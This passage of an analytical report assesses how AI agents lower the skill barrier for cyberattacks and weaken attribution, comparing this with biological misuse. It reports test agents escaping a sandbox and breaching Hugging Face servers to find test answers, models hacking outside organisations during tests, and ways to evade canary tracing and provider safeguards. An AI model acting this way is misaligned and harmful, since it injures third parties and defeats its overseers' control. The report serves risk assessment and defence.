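Only 54 of the 832 accounts (6.5%) used AI to move through a network after breaking in, while 560 (67%) used it to develop malware and 84% used it for some form of evasion. Those 54 accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, since Guru and colleagues gave some of the highest risk weights to techniques like moving through a network.

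The low figure is a reason not to assume that most misusers were running complete attacks with AI by early 2026. Some of the others may have done the later work themselves or used another company's model for it, and some may never have got into a network. The study can't distinguish between these possibilities. Its score measures how concerning the use of AI was. Guru and colleagues explain that the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed, so the study provides no success rate for skilled or unskilled attackers.

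GTG-1002, which scored the maximum of 100, stood out for its scaffolding. It used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more. Guru and colleagues expect scaffolding to become the main difference between attackers. People who can build it would then keep an advantage, but only where the public frameworks aren't good enough.

### Do sophisticated attacks still need sophisticated attackers?

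In September 2026, Anthropic went further and said that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Its evidence was that a hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause), several criminals and a state spy had each attacked many organisations in ways that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) similarly quotes South Korea's president as saying that people can now use AI to "hack with ease even without specialized skills".

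Replacing a team of experts with one expert is different from replacing experts with beginners. Suppose 1,000 skilled attackers each make five attempts a year, for a total of 5,000. If agents let each of them make 50, the total rises to 50,000. If 20,000 beginners can also make 50 attempts each, it rises to 1,050,000. Anthropic's cases are good evidence for the first increase, but most are poor evidence for the second because the operators were not beginners.

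GTG-20006's methods and targets matched those of a Russian state group, and GTG-10007 included a student who had interned at a security company. GTG-50020 had already broken into hotel-booking and payment companies before turning to the AI industry. Anthropic also reports that a person directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins, so the most harmful attacks were not always the most autonomous.

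The best example supporting Anthropic's claim is GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist who worked alone in the spring of 2026. The hacktivist tracked 42 targets, including political parties, news organisations and think tanks in Europe, and got into at least 14 of them. With Claude's help, they found a way to exploit a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program that runs many websites, and used it against at least four victims. Agents took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions from a company that provides software for political campaigns.

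The hacktivist also tampered with a victim's backups, so that restoring them would bring the infection back. After the thefts, they built a search engine that combined the stolen data with tens of millions of records from earlier leaks. Users could search by name for people connected to the targeted political movement. The campaign ran for a month on stolen AI access keys.

GTG-50029 is strong evidence that one person without known state support can do what used to take a team, but weaker evidence that the person needed no skill. Anthropic treats the case as an example of AI turning low-level hacktivists into serious threats, but it doesn't describe this hacktivist's training. The hacktivist organised several agents and used different models to check findings, which suggests some understanding of software, despite relying on public frameworks and Claude for much of the work. The case also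 doesn't test the ability to make money from an attack, one of the skills agents replace least, because a political attacker doesn't need it. The case of the novice who breached 14 companies is better evidence about beginners.

Press reports can make an attacker seem less skilled than he was. The Korean trade-press report *'모두의 AI 해킹' 시대 왔나…개인정보 820만건 탈취 일당 덜미* (박, 2026) presents the theft of 8.2 million records as a sign that anyone can now hack with AI, because the alleged ringleader had not studied computing. But the Taiwanese news report *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資* (何, 2026) adds that he had carried out simulated attacks for a security company from 2019 to 2022.

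The Korean case is more useful for measuring how much AI helps an experienced attacker. The group broke into about 90 organisations in 13 months. Police attribute 60 of these to the last 44 days, after the ringleader started using a programming agent and Artex, which leaves about 30 for the previous year. The rate therefore rose roughly 16-fold. AI may not explain the whole increase, since the ringleader had also had a year of practice and police may have missed some earlier victims. Because he was already trained, the increase also doesn't show how many break-ins a beginner would have managed.

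### What trials have found

A controlled trial with novices would be better evidence than any number of cases, because it would include the people who failed. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes such a trial, which the research organisation RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. In it, 157 people, from novices to those with technical backgrounds, attempted a set of hacking challenges, and a randomly chosen half were allowed to use leading AI models.

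AI made little measurable difference to whether people completed any of the three full attack chains. On the easiest chain, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI, but this was not statistically significant either. AI helped most at the start, where it seems to have given novices basic skills or the motivation to continue.

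A result that isn't significant doesn't prove that AI has no effect. If 10% of novices could complete the easiest chain without AI and 28% with it, a trial would need about 70 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Aguirre and colleagues had about 78 people in each group, including technical participants, so they probably had too few novices. Refusals may also have reduced the effect. Half of the participants with AI encountered refusals, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times.

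The participants in that trial used the models as chatbots, so they had to carry out the advice themselves. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple instructions that contained no real knowledge of hacking, and had to intervene mainly when a process got stuck.

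Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve the challenges. This inference is reasonable, but they didn't test it on novices. A beginner might give up when a process got stuck, or believe a false report of success. The targets were also passive, and one model benefited from progress another had already made on the same system. Even so, the result is a good reason not to use the 2025 trial as evidence that novices still can't attack weak targets.

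Yu and colleagues used a harder target in their trial, a network with an outer zone that anyone could reach and several internal zones behind it. They paired the 40 participants by experience and gave one member of each pair Claude Code with the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Thirteen of the 20 people with AI found weaknesses in the internal zones, compared with three of the 20 without it.

When the researchers ran the same agent without a person, it found 22 weaknesses in the outer zone but never got further. It spent its time on one web application. When a participant's model got stuck on the same application, the participant moved the model to another one that led inside. Participants with AI intervened about 57 times each on average, or once every eight or nine minutes. In nearly half of these interventions, they told the model what to do next.

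The agent's failure on its own is weak evidence, because Yu and colleagues report only one such run. An agent with a 30% chance of getting inside would still fail 70% of the time. The difference between 13 and three is much better evidence that AI helps people, but the participants in each pair had similar experience, so the comparison doesn't show whether experience still matters. The highest individual score came from someone without AI, so some people's skill helped them more than the agent helped others.

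Evidence about who gains most is mixed. Aguirre and colleagues saw larger, though uncertain, gains among novices. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a hacking competition in which 120 of 1,078 teams used AI agents. Experienced teams gained most from the agents, while less skilled teams did worse with them. Hack The Box, which ran the competition, did not assign the agents at random, so the teams that used them may have differed in other ways.

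A better trial would compare novices and professionals, some with the same up-to-date agent and some without it. Participants would attack both weak and strong networks, with defenders who could respond. After the break-in, the trial would check whether participants had left traces of themselves and whether they could tell real results from false ones. Researchers could test extortion safely by having actors play the victims.

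### Laboratory work as a barrier in biology

In mid-2025, novices with chatbots did about as badly in biology as in hacking. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of tasks that together resembled making a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Active Site, which ran the trial, adds in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that participants had eight weeks and that the AI group did better on 16 of 17 smaller measures.

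AI helped novices much more when they only had to work at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on questions and tasks relevant to biological security. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such studies, the study involved 57 novices, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it.

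The main reason to think that the skill barrier has fallen further in hacking than in biology is that an AI model can do computer work itself, while laboratory work still needs a person. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* points out that a model can find a flaw, write an exploit and use it directly, whereas a biological attacker has to obtain materials, get access to equipment and make the procedure work. Now that agents have replaced chatbots, a novice hacker no longer has to carry out the model's advice, but a novice in a laboratory still has to handle the samples.

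The comparison is not quite fair because it sets hacking agents from 2026 against a laboratory trial with models from 2025. Newer models may be better at explaining why an experiment failed, and SecureBio's index of biological abilities includes writing code for laboratory machines. If remote or automated laboratories let outsiders run dangerous work, an agent could also take over some of the laboratory handling.

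Hacking also has barriers that an agent can't remove by working at a computer, such as the need to get paid without getting caught. But criminals face that problem after the break-in, when they already have the victim's data, so it may do little to protect the victim. In biology, a novice who fails in the laboratory never has a weapon to use. Agents therefore remove more of the skill barrier in hacking than in biology, at least for attacks that aim to steal or destroy data on weak targets.

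### Models H and W

Suppose an assessor runs the better trial with H, and W does equally well. In this invented example, each group tries to enter 20 weak networks and 20 strong ones:

| | Weak networks entered, without the agent | Weak networks entered, with it | Strong networks entered, without the agent | Strong networks entered, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Professionals | 2 | 14 | 1 | 5 |

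Against weak networks, the agent takes novices from no successful break-ins to 86% of the professionals' total, so the need for skill no longer limits who can break into these targets. The gap between the two groups is two networks with or without the agent, which is misleading because it doesn't reflect the novices' improvement. Against strong networks, the agent widens the gap from one network to five, because only the professionals can make use of its help.

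An assessor has to classify targets by their defences rather than their importance. Park (2026), in *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*, reports that South Korean regulators found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 financial firms they had reviewed by early October. A novice with H or W might get into some of those firms, even though banks are usually considered hard targets.

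H may require one skill that W does not, because its operator has to avoid or get past the provider's safeguards, or obtain a stolen key as GTG-50029 did. W's operator needs suitable hardware and has to set up the model, but can get help with both. Real attackers also mix the two kinds of model. According to the security company CrowdStrike, as reported in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026), the attacker behind several Korean bank breaches combined Artex with the open-weight GLM-5.3, a DeepSeek model and xAI's Grok 4.6.

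For strong targets, the assessor should test H and W both alone and with skilled people. In Yu and colleagues' trial, the agent alone never got into the internal network, but 13 people got in with its help. A developer that tested only the agent would have missed this. No novice succeeded against strong networks, but that could also change quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra completed Zero Energy without human help, so a novice with a model of that strength might need little more than access to it and a goal, at least where no security team is watching.

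## Testing whether attacks can still be traced

An attacker who no longer needs skill may still hold back for fear of arrest. An assessor therefore has to find out whether investigators can still identify the people behind attacks by AI agents, and whether identifying them helps prevent attacks.

### The evidence investigators use

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014), which Murphy and Stone draw on, describes attribution as reducing uncertainty on three levels. Technical analysts work out how the attack happened. Others combine those findings with what they know about possible attackers. Political leaders then judge who was responsible and how sure they need to be before saying so. Rid and Buchanan write that "attribution is what states make of it", because the answer depends partly on how much effort a government puts in.

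Investigators can draw on five main kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Examples | What a hacking agent changes |
|---|---|---|
| Technical traces | Reused malicious code, file names, hours of activity | An agent can write new code for each target and work at any hour |
| Habits of method | A preferred way of collecting passwords or moving between machines | Operators using the same agent may share its habits, or tell it to copy another group's |
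| Infrastructure and money | Rented servers, web addresses, cryptocurrency payments | Less, because somebody still has to obtain the servers and collect the proceeds |
| Motive | Who would want the stolen data | More groups can carry out attacks that once pointed to a state |
| Intelligence sources | Informants, intercepted messages | Little, as long as people plan the attack and talk about it |

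Anthropic adds that the sophistication of an attack is no longer a reliable clue to who is behind it.

A simple calculation shows what the loss of one kind of evidence does. An investigator can multiply the odds that a particular group is responsible by a ratio for each piece of evidence. The ratio, *L*, is how many times likelier the evidence would be if that group were responsible than if somebody else were. When the pieces are independent:

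new odds = old odds × L₁ × L₂ × L₃

In an invented case, an investigator starts with odds of 1 to 10 that a particular group carried out an attack. The evidence from the attacker's methods has a likelihood ratio of 20, the infrastructure 10 and the motive 3. Multiplying the starting odds by these ratios gives 60 to 1 in favour, a probability of about 98%. If anyone with an agent can copy the group's methods, the ratio for methods falls to 1, and the final odds are only 3 to 1 (75%). That might be enough to warn other possible victims, but not to convict anyone.

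Overlooking the imitation is the more dangerous mistake, because an investigator who still gives the copied habits a ratio of 20 will be 98% sure of a conclusion that the evidence does not support.

### Identification, timing and punishment

Calling an attack "traceable" can mean that investigators can identify the attacker, that they can do so in time to limit the harm, or that somebody can punish the attacker afterwards. Investigators often achieve only the first. The Record's *FBI attributes largest crypto hack of 2024 to North Korea’s TraderTraitor* describes the theft of $308 million from DMM, a Japanese cryptocurrency platform. Hackers working for North Korea broke into a wallet-software company in March 2024, used that access to reach DMM and took the money in May. American and Japanese agencies publicly named the group in December, too late to stop the theft, and North Korea was unlikely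 to hand over the hackers.

For deterrence, all that matters is the punishment an attacker expects:

expected penalty = i × r × S

An attacker's expected penalty is *i* × *r* × *S*, where *i* is the chance of being identified, *r* is the chance of being punished once identified, and *S* is the amount the attacker would pay to avoid the punishment. Suppose a criminal expects to gain $100,000 and would pay $1 million to avoid prison. If investigators identify half of such criminals and courts punish 30% of those, the expected penalty is $150,000, which is more than the criminal expects to gain. If AI agents reduce the share identified to 20%, the expected penalty falls to $60,000 and the crime becomes worthwhile for the criminal.

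For a hacker whose own government protects them, *r* is close to zero, so better identification hardly matters. American officials blamed North Korea for the attack on Sony Pictures in 2014, but its hackers went on to release WannaCry and rob DMM. Criminals without such protection have more to fear, even abroad. Murphy and Stone mention the arrest of an alleged Chinese hacker who was travelling in Italy.

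Egloff points out in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that investigators have attributed much of the significant cyber activity, contrary to conventional wisdom, although the work is tedious. This is good reason to reject the idea that attackers are usually anonymous. It is less reassuring about thousands of small intrusions, each of which may be too minor to justify months of work.

### One model imitating five state groups

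Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested how well an agent can copy other attackers' habits in *Synthetic APTs* (2026). An APT, or "advanced persistent threat", is a well-resourced hacking group that usually works for a state. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 instructions based on the public MITRE ATT&CK profiles of three Russian groups, one Chinese group and one North Korean group.

Each imitation attacked two cyber ranges, one modelled on a company network and the other on a military exercise. It attacked each range twice, once against a defending agent running Opus 4.6 and once against one running a much smaller model, so the five imitations made 20 runs in total. The defender had 30 minutes to prepare, and the attacker then had about five and a half hours.

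All 10 attacks on the company network succeeded, each taking over between 2 and 12 machines. All 10 attacks on the military network failed or stalled, because barriers between its parts kept the attackers near the edge. In one of these, the attacker took over two machines, but only after the defender's session had ended. The group the agent was imitating made no difference to whether the attacker or the defender won.

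On the company network, 55–80% of the techniques that the researchers observed for each group appeared in its official profile. The match was closest for APT29, a Russian group (33 of 41 techniques), and weakest for North Korea's Lazarus Group (21 of 38). Balassone and colleagues conclude that someone could plausibly mistake the imitations for the real groups, and that it would be easy to provoke a false accusation against another country.

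These percentages are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they seem. Official profiles include techniques that many intruders use, so an attacker imitating nobody might also match much of a profile. To interpret an 80% match with APT29, an assessor would need to know how well the same run matched the other four groups. An even better test would be to give the logs to analysts who did not know about the imitation and ask them to name the attacker.

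The agents also left out much of what makes real groups recognisable. They did not break in through phishing, build their own malware, encrypt their communications with the machines they controlled or try to destroy evidence. All 20 runs began with the same scanning and password guessing. In eight of the ten attacks on the company network, the agent took over the defenders' own management software, a step that none of the profiles describes. An investigator who recognised these shared habits might correctly conclude that an agent was responsible, but would not know who had sent it.

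Most of the team works at Alias Robotics, which builds such agents and so has a commercial interest in showing how capable they are. The main experiments used only one attacking model and one scaffolding. A preliminary check with different scaffolding reproduced the match for two of the five groups.

The study is reasonable evidence that investigators should rely less on attackers' usual methods to identify them, but it does little to weaken the other kinds of evidence. Opus 4.6 is also a hosted model, so a criminal who carried out these attacks through Anthropic's servers would have left records with the company, however well they imitated North Korea.

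### The Hugging Face intrusion

An attack carried out by hand leaves no such records with an AI company. A hosted agent therefore creates a new kind of evidence, though it also weakens older kinds. An intrusion in July 2026 shows how useful the new evidence can be and why it may take time to reach the victim.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was testing models on ExploitGym, the set of known flaws on which Cheng and colleagues had tested Mythos Preview. It had switched off some of the models' safeguards to measure what they could do. Agents found a previously unknown flaw in the service that supplied them with software, and used it to get onto the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections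 of code.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and contained it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The company could tell that an autonomous agent had carried out the attack from start to finish, but not which model the agent used, or even whether the model was hosted or open-weight.

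For the investigation, Hugging Face first gave its evidence to leading hosted commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers.

Meanwhile, OpenAI held the records but did not know they concerned Hugging Face. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert led its staff to investigate what the agents had been doing. On 20 July they found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and told Hugging Face.

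Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of these credentials during its own investigation. It had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. The companies concluded from these matches that they were investigating the same incident, and the next day OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

Neither company had made the connection alone, although Hugging Face had one important clue in the server name. Ordinary evidence about infrastructure and credentials established the connection, not anything distinctive about how the model behaved. The identification came a week after the intrusion ended, so it helped the investigation but did not prevent the harm.

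OpenAI's records had not led to an earlier response either. A security tool raised an alert about related activity on 27 June, and the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. A provider's logs help only if somebody examines them and understands what they mean.

This attack was also easier to trace than most criminal ones, because OpenAI was both the provider and the operator and, unlike a criminal, had no wish to hide the attack once it understood what had happened. But it is harder to punish. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, but its chief executive believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. The threat of prison cannot deter an attack that nobody ordered, although liability might make developers more careful.

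Other intrusions would probably have stayed unknown without the developer's records. ABC News' *'A concern to all'* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models hacked outside organisations in three incidents during tests. None of the victims noticed, and the attacks became public because Anthropic disclosed them.

### Tracing an agent with a canary

Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to connect what a victim sees with a provider's records. An investigator places a distinctive signal, called a canary, in something the agent will read. The agent sends it to the model, so it appears in the provider's logs. The method has four steps:

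1. An authorised investigator, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, chooses several signals at random and places them in the agent's path.
2. The investigator notes when the agent reads them, then sends the signals and a narrow period of time to each provider that might be hosting the model.
3. Each provider searches its records from that period for sessions that contain enough of the signals.
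4. The provider reviews the matches, and can warn the customer, suspend the account or, under legal process, give the customer's details to the investigator.

The simplest canary is a unique piece of text, such as an invented reference number in a message, that providers can find with an ordinary text search. In the study, the search found every reference code placed in a conversation and every random identifier placed in a hacking test, as long as the text reached the model. Such a search is enough to trace an operator who isn't trying to hide, such as a company whose agent has gone wrong.

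A criminal could remove the reference number by having another program rewrite everything before the model reads it. Chocron and colleagues therefore also use features of meaning or structure, such as the purpose and layout of a web page. Many innocent sessions share any one of these features, but fewer share a particular combination at a particular time. In the main comparison, the investigator chose five features. A web or hacking session counted as a match if it contained at least four of them, and a conversation if it contained at least three.

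| | Hacking agents | Web-reading agents | Conversation agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked sessions found, no evasion | 96.4% | 96.9% | 96.4% |
| Found after the operator rephrased everything | 92.9% | 96.2% | 83.1% |
| Found after the operator rewrote every feature on the known list of possible signals | 71.4% | 93.9% | 19.2% |
| Unmarked sessions wrongly matched | 3.6% | 10.6% | 1.5% |

Evasion makes the agent less effective because the operator removes some of the information it needs. The hacking agent solved 46% of its puzzles when the pages contained no canaries, 39% with six features added, and 31% with seven. When the operator rewrote the features, the last two rates fell to 17% and 9%. An operator could instead discard everything that contained many possible signals, but in another test this also discarded about 43% of the harmless hacking sessions.

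Even a low rate of false matches is a problem when many sessions are active. If 10,000 sessions are active during the period, a 3.6% rate produces about 360 innocent matches alongside the guilty one. A provider could shorten the list by keeping only sessions its other systems had flagged as hacking. If these were 1% of all sessions and false matches were spread evenly, about four innocent ones would remain. Some of those might belong to professional penetration testers, so a match is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove guilt.

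The results may also be better than a provider would get in practice. The hacking agent used a small model on 15 specially built puzzles, and the researchers estimated its false-match rate from only 150 sessions. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made the signals easier to find.

The method also works only if the model is hosted and its provider keeps records for each account and searches them honestly. The investigator must also be able to put something where the agent will read it, which usually requires the victim to notice the attack while it is still going on. In three of the ten attacks on the company network in Balassone and colleagues' study, the defender never noticed the attacker. In the July intrusion, a canary would have worked only if Hugging Face had planted it in time and OpenAI had searched the records of its internal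 tests as well as its customers' accounts.

If these conditions hold, the method could be most useful against attacks at scale. Chocron and colleagues argue that existing investigative methods can solve individual cases but take too much work to use on every incident. A quick search of a provider's logs could link many small intrusions to one account.

### Stolen keys, resellers and open-weight models

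Even a perfect search identifies only an account, which may not belong to the attacker. A stolen access key gives an attacker what Anthropic calls "cover", because the records point to the key's legitimate owner. GTG-50029, the hacktivist who attacked European political organisations, switched between stolen keys to blend in with their owners' traffic. GTG-50020 moved its attacks to a victim's keys as soon as it obtained them.

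An attacker who uses a stolen key hides their identity much better than the attack itself. The provider can still read the requests, which may reveal the attacker's language, aims and mistakes. It can also cancel the key and warn the targets, so it can often act in time without knowing who the attacker is.

Resellers add another layer between the provider and the attacker. Anthropic describes a criminal market in which thieves sell keys to brokers, who supply them to unauthorised resellers. A reseller uses each key until it runs out and then replaces it. The provider's records may lead only to the key's original owner or the reseller, and the reseller may keep no useful records of its customers.

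Buyers in this market can't always be sure which model they are using. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, sold cheap access to what it claimed was Claude but sent the requests to a different model. It also stole its customers' Anthropic accounts and resold them. If a buyer used this service in an attack, an investigator who asked only Anthropic about the attacker's requests would find nothing, because another company's model had handled them.

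When an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computers, no provider is involved. Chocron and colleagues exclude this case from their method. But tracing depends on where the model runs, not on whether its weights are public. Companies also host open-weight models for customers, and an attacker who uses one of these services leaves records with the company.

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) compares the traces that AI agents leave in different setups. The paper is about detecting AI systems that have escaped human control, but criminals' agents leave many of the same traces. It draws on 14 interviews with specialists and concludes that outsiders can see less as an agent moves from cloud services to fully local computers. It also concludes that the most reliable place to detect an agent is network traffic to model providers, which a local model does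 not produce.

Attackers who rent the hardware for a local model leave payment and account details with the rental company, though they can rent under a false name. Attackers who buy the hardware leave less for investigators to find during an attack.

### What still exposes the people behind an attack

Attackers can use agents to change their code, but their goals are harder to change. GTG-20006's agents kept disguising the group's malicious programs, but its targets still gave investigators good reason to suspect Russia. The group repeatedly attacked Ukraine's government, military and diplomats, and stole technology from companies that make drone parts.

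Anthropic also identified a Russian-speaking operator using the name "JackPoterz". The group had taken over the Wi-Fi systems of hotel suppliers to reach guests connected to Ukraine, a method Microsoft described publicly in July 2026. Anthropic considers the evidence consistent with reports linking the operation to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state group.

Midnight Blizzard is another name for APT29, the group that Balassone and colleagues' agent imitated most closely. An impostor could therefore copy some of its methods and pretend to speak Russian. It would be harder to fake months of interest in Ukrainian officials and drone suppliers without doing much of the spying that Russia would want. Together, the methods, language and targets make the attribution persuasive, though Anthropic's wording is cautious and outsiders can't check all of its evidence.

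The group used a hosted model, so Anthropic could read much of what they asked Claude to do. The case shows that agents do not make their operators anonymous, but investigators might have learned less if the group had used a local model.

Thieves also have to move the money, and cryptocurrency payments usually leave a public record. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. "FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft..." (The Record, November 2026) reports that the FBI attributed the theft to the same North Korean group that had robbed DMM. The attribution took less than six weeks, compared with about seven months for DMM.

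The Binance theft is only modest evidence that investigators can trace attacks by agents. According to Binance's investigation, which Futurism reported in November 2026, the attackers' months of preparation included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. In "Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says" (The Jerusalem Post, November 2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the tool belonged to Binance and that the rest of the attack needed no AI. People therefore probably left many of the usual traces. The theft is stronger evidence about deterrence, because less than two years after the FBI publicly identified the group in December 2024, the group stole about 20 times as much as it had taken from DMM.

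Large campaigns can also give investigators more chances to find a mistake. If each intrusion has a chance *q* of exposing its operator, and the chances are independent, the probability of exposure after *n* intrusions is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each intrusion has a 1% chance of exposing the operator, someone who makes five has about a 5% chance of being exposed, and someone who uses agents to make 400 has a 98% chance. This works against the argument from autonomy, because the increase in scale that makes agents profitable can also make their operators more likely to be exposed.

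The effect depends on how many intrusions are investigated. If investigators have time to examine only one in a hundred, *q* falls to 0.01% and the chance of exposure after 400 intrusions is only about 4%. The chances are also not really independent, since copies of an agent may all protect the operator equally well. But one careless mistake with a server can expose a whole campaign, as it did for the novice who attacked European banks. South Korean police also arrested seven suspects in the thefts from about 90 organisations, so using agents has not always prevented arrest.

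### Tracing biological attacks

Biological attacks can be very hard to trace too. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army laboratory, had sent the letters, but it did not close its investigation until 2010. Ivins had died in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. In 2011, a committee of the US National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish definitively where the anthrax came from.

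Investigators may not realise that an attack has taken place. In 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated restaurant food with salmonella, and 751 people fell ill. Health officials at first blamed infected restaurant workers. Investigators learned that the contamination was deliberate about a year later, after the commune's leader publicly accused some of its members.

Two cases can't show what share of biological attackers investigators would catch. A biological attacker leaves evidence that a hacker does not, such as samples of the organism, purchases of equipment and the memories of colleagues. But illness can appear days after the release, so investigators may well identify the attacker too late. Hacking was probably never much easier to trace than biological attacks, at least when the hackers worked for a government that protected them. Where AI agents make hackers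 harder to trace, the two fields become more alike, and developers who don't rely on catching biological attackers have less reason to rely on catching hackers.

### Models H and W

H, the hosted model, and W, the open-weight one, have had the same results so far because they are equally capable. Here their results differ sharply. Suppose an assessor stages 20 intrusions of each kind in a cyber range and gives investigators 30 days to identify the operators. One group of attackers works without agents, because otherwise there would be no way to tell whether agents had made tracing harder. In this invented example, the investigators identify:

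| Attackers | From the victims' evidence alone | With the model provider's records as well |
|---|---|---|
| People without agents | 8 of 20 | No such records |
| People using H through their own accounts | 4 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| People using H through stolen keys | 4 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| People using W on their own computers | 4 of 20 | No such records |

Attacks with either model are half as easy to trace from the victims' evidence as attacks without one. When operators use H through their own accounts, the provider's records make their attacks easier to trace than attacks without a model. The figure of 17 assumes that the provider checks who its customers are, since an account in a false name could hide an operator as well as a stolen key does.

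The assessor should also record how long each identification takes and whether anyone could have stopped the campaign sooner. H's provider can cancel an account or a stolen key within hours of recognising an attack, even if nobody ever identifies the attacker, but W's developer can't cancel either. Punishment is harder to test in a cyber range, but it should be much the same for both models because it depends on where the operators live and who protects them.

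Traceability is therefore still a reason for leniency with H, provided that its provider checks customers, keeps useful records and responds quickly to victims. It is a much weaker reason with W. If both models are available, attackers who fear arrest will choose W, and investigators using H's records will mostly identify careless ones. But while the best open-weight models remain months behind the best hosted ones, an attacker who wants the strongest help has to use a hosted model and risk leaving evidence with its provider.

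## Checking the remaining differences between cyber and biological misuse

Even if agents weaken all three reasons for leniency, the argument from autonomy is incomplete until someone shows that no other difference between the fields justifies looser rules for hacking. Four properties of the harm could justify them: whether it spreads without further effort from the attacker, whether victims can undo it, how long repairs take, and whether it is one event or many separate ones.

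Not all biological weapons are contagious. Anthrax doesn't normally pass from person to person, so the 2001 anthrax letters harmed only people who came into contact with the spores. A contagious virus can keep spreading from patient to patient long after the attacker has stopped. Developers restrict help with both kinds of weapon, so contagion can explain only part of their strictness.

### Worms and contagion

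The nearest equivalent of contagion in computing is the worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one that infected thousands of machines within a day, about 10% of all the computers then on the internet. It destroyed no files, but it made so many copies of itself that many machines became unusable.

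NotPetya did far more damage. In June 2017, Russian military hackers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread through the networks of companies that did business in Ukraine. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers.

Both worms reached this scale without AI, but neither could adapt. The Morris worm ran on only two types of computer and tried a short list of methods. NotPetya could exploit flaws in Windows and reuse passwords it found on infected machines, so it reached some fully updated computers. But researchers soon discovered that a file with a particular name stopped it from damaging a computer, and the program could not change itself to get around this.

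A formula from the study of epidemics shows what adaptation would change. Let *R₀* be the number of further computers that each infected one would infect if none had protection, and *s* the share that are protected against a given method. A worm with one method then infects, on average:

R = R₀(1 − s)

If *R* is below 1, the outbreak dies out. An agent that can try *k* independent methods fails only against computers protected from all of them, so for the agent:

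R = R₀(1 − sᵏ)

Suppose *R₀* is 5 and 90% of computers are protected against any one method. A worm with one method has an *R* of 0.5 and soon disappears. An agent with three methods has an *R* of about 1.36 and keeps spreading. This calculation assumes that protection against each method is independent, so it overstates the agent's advantage if the same careful owners are protected against all three. Biological viruses also get past defences by changing, but they change through random mutation, while an agent could look for a new method on purpose.

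The agents in Anthropic's cases did not spread in this sense. An operator chose most of the targets, and each new network took more computing and attention. The closest case is GTG-50014's theft of other companies' login tokens from one supplier. Those tokens could give the attacker access to many more victims, but only if the attacker chose to continue.

### The study of highly autonomous agents

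In March 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published a study of "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents", which might remove the need for an operator. Such an agent could run a complete campaign against well-defended networks for weeks or months without supervision. It would have to hack at a professional level, obtain its own computers and money, coordinate its copies and avoid being shut down.

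The study sets the minimum at the work of ten experienced hackers over several months with up to $1 million. The researchers' Just Security article, *When AI Runs the Operations*, describes a higher minimum of roughly tens of hackers and at least $1 million. Anyone assessing whether a model qualifies should therefore state which minimum applies.

The researchers estimated that these agents might become feasible between 2028 and 2030. They started from the longest tasks that models could complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. If that length is *h* hours and doubles every *T* months, the wait until models can do a month of expert work (about 192 hours) is:

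months = T × log₂(192 / h)

| | Software engineering (METR) | Hacking (AISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting length | 6 hours 34 minutes, December 2025 | 1 hour 20 minutes, about mid-2025 |
| Doubling time | 7 months | 8 months |
| Doublings needed | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| Date reached | Late 2028 | Spring 2030 |

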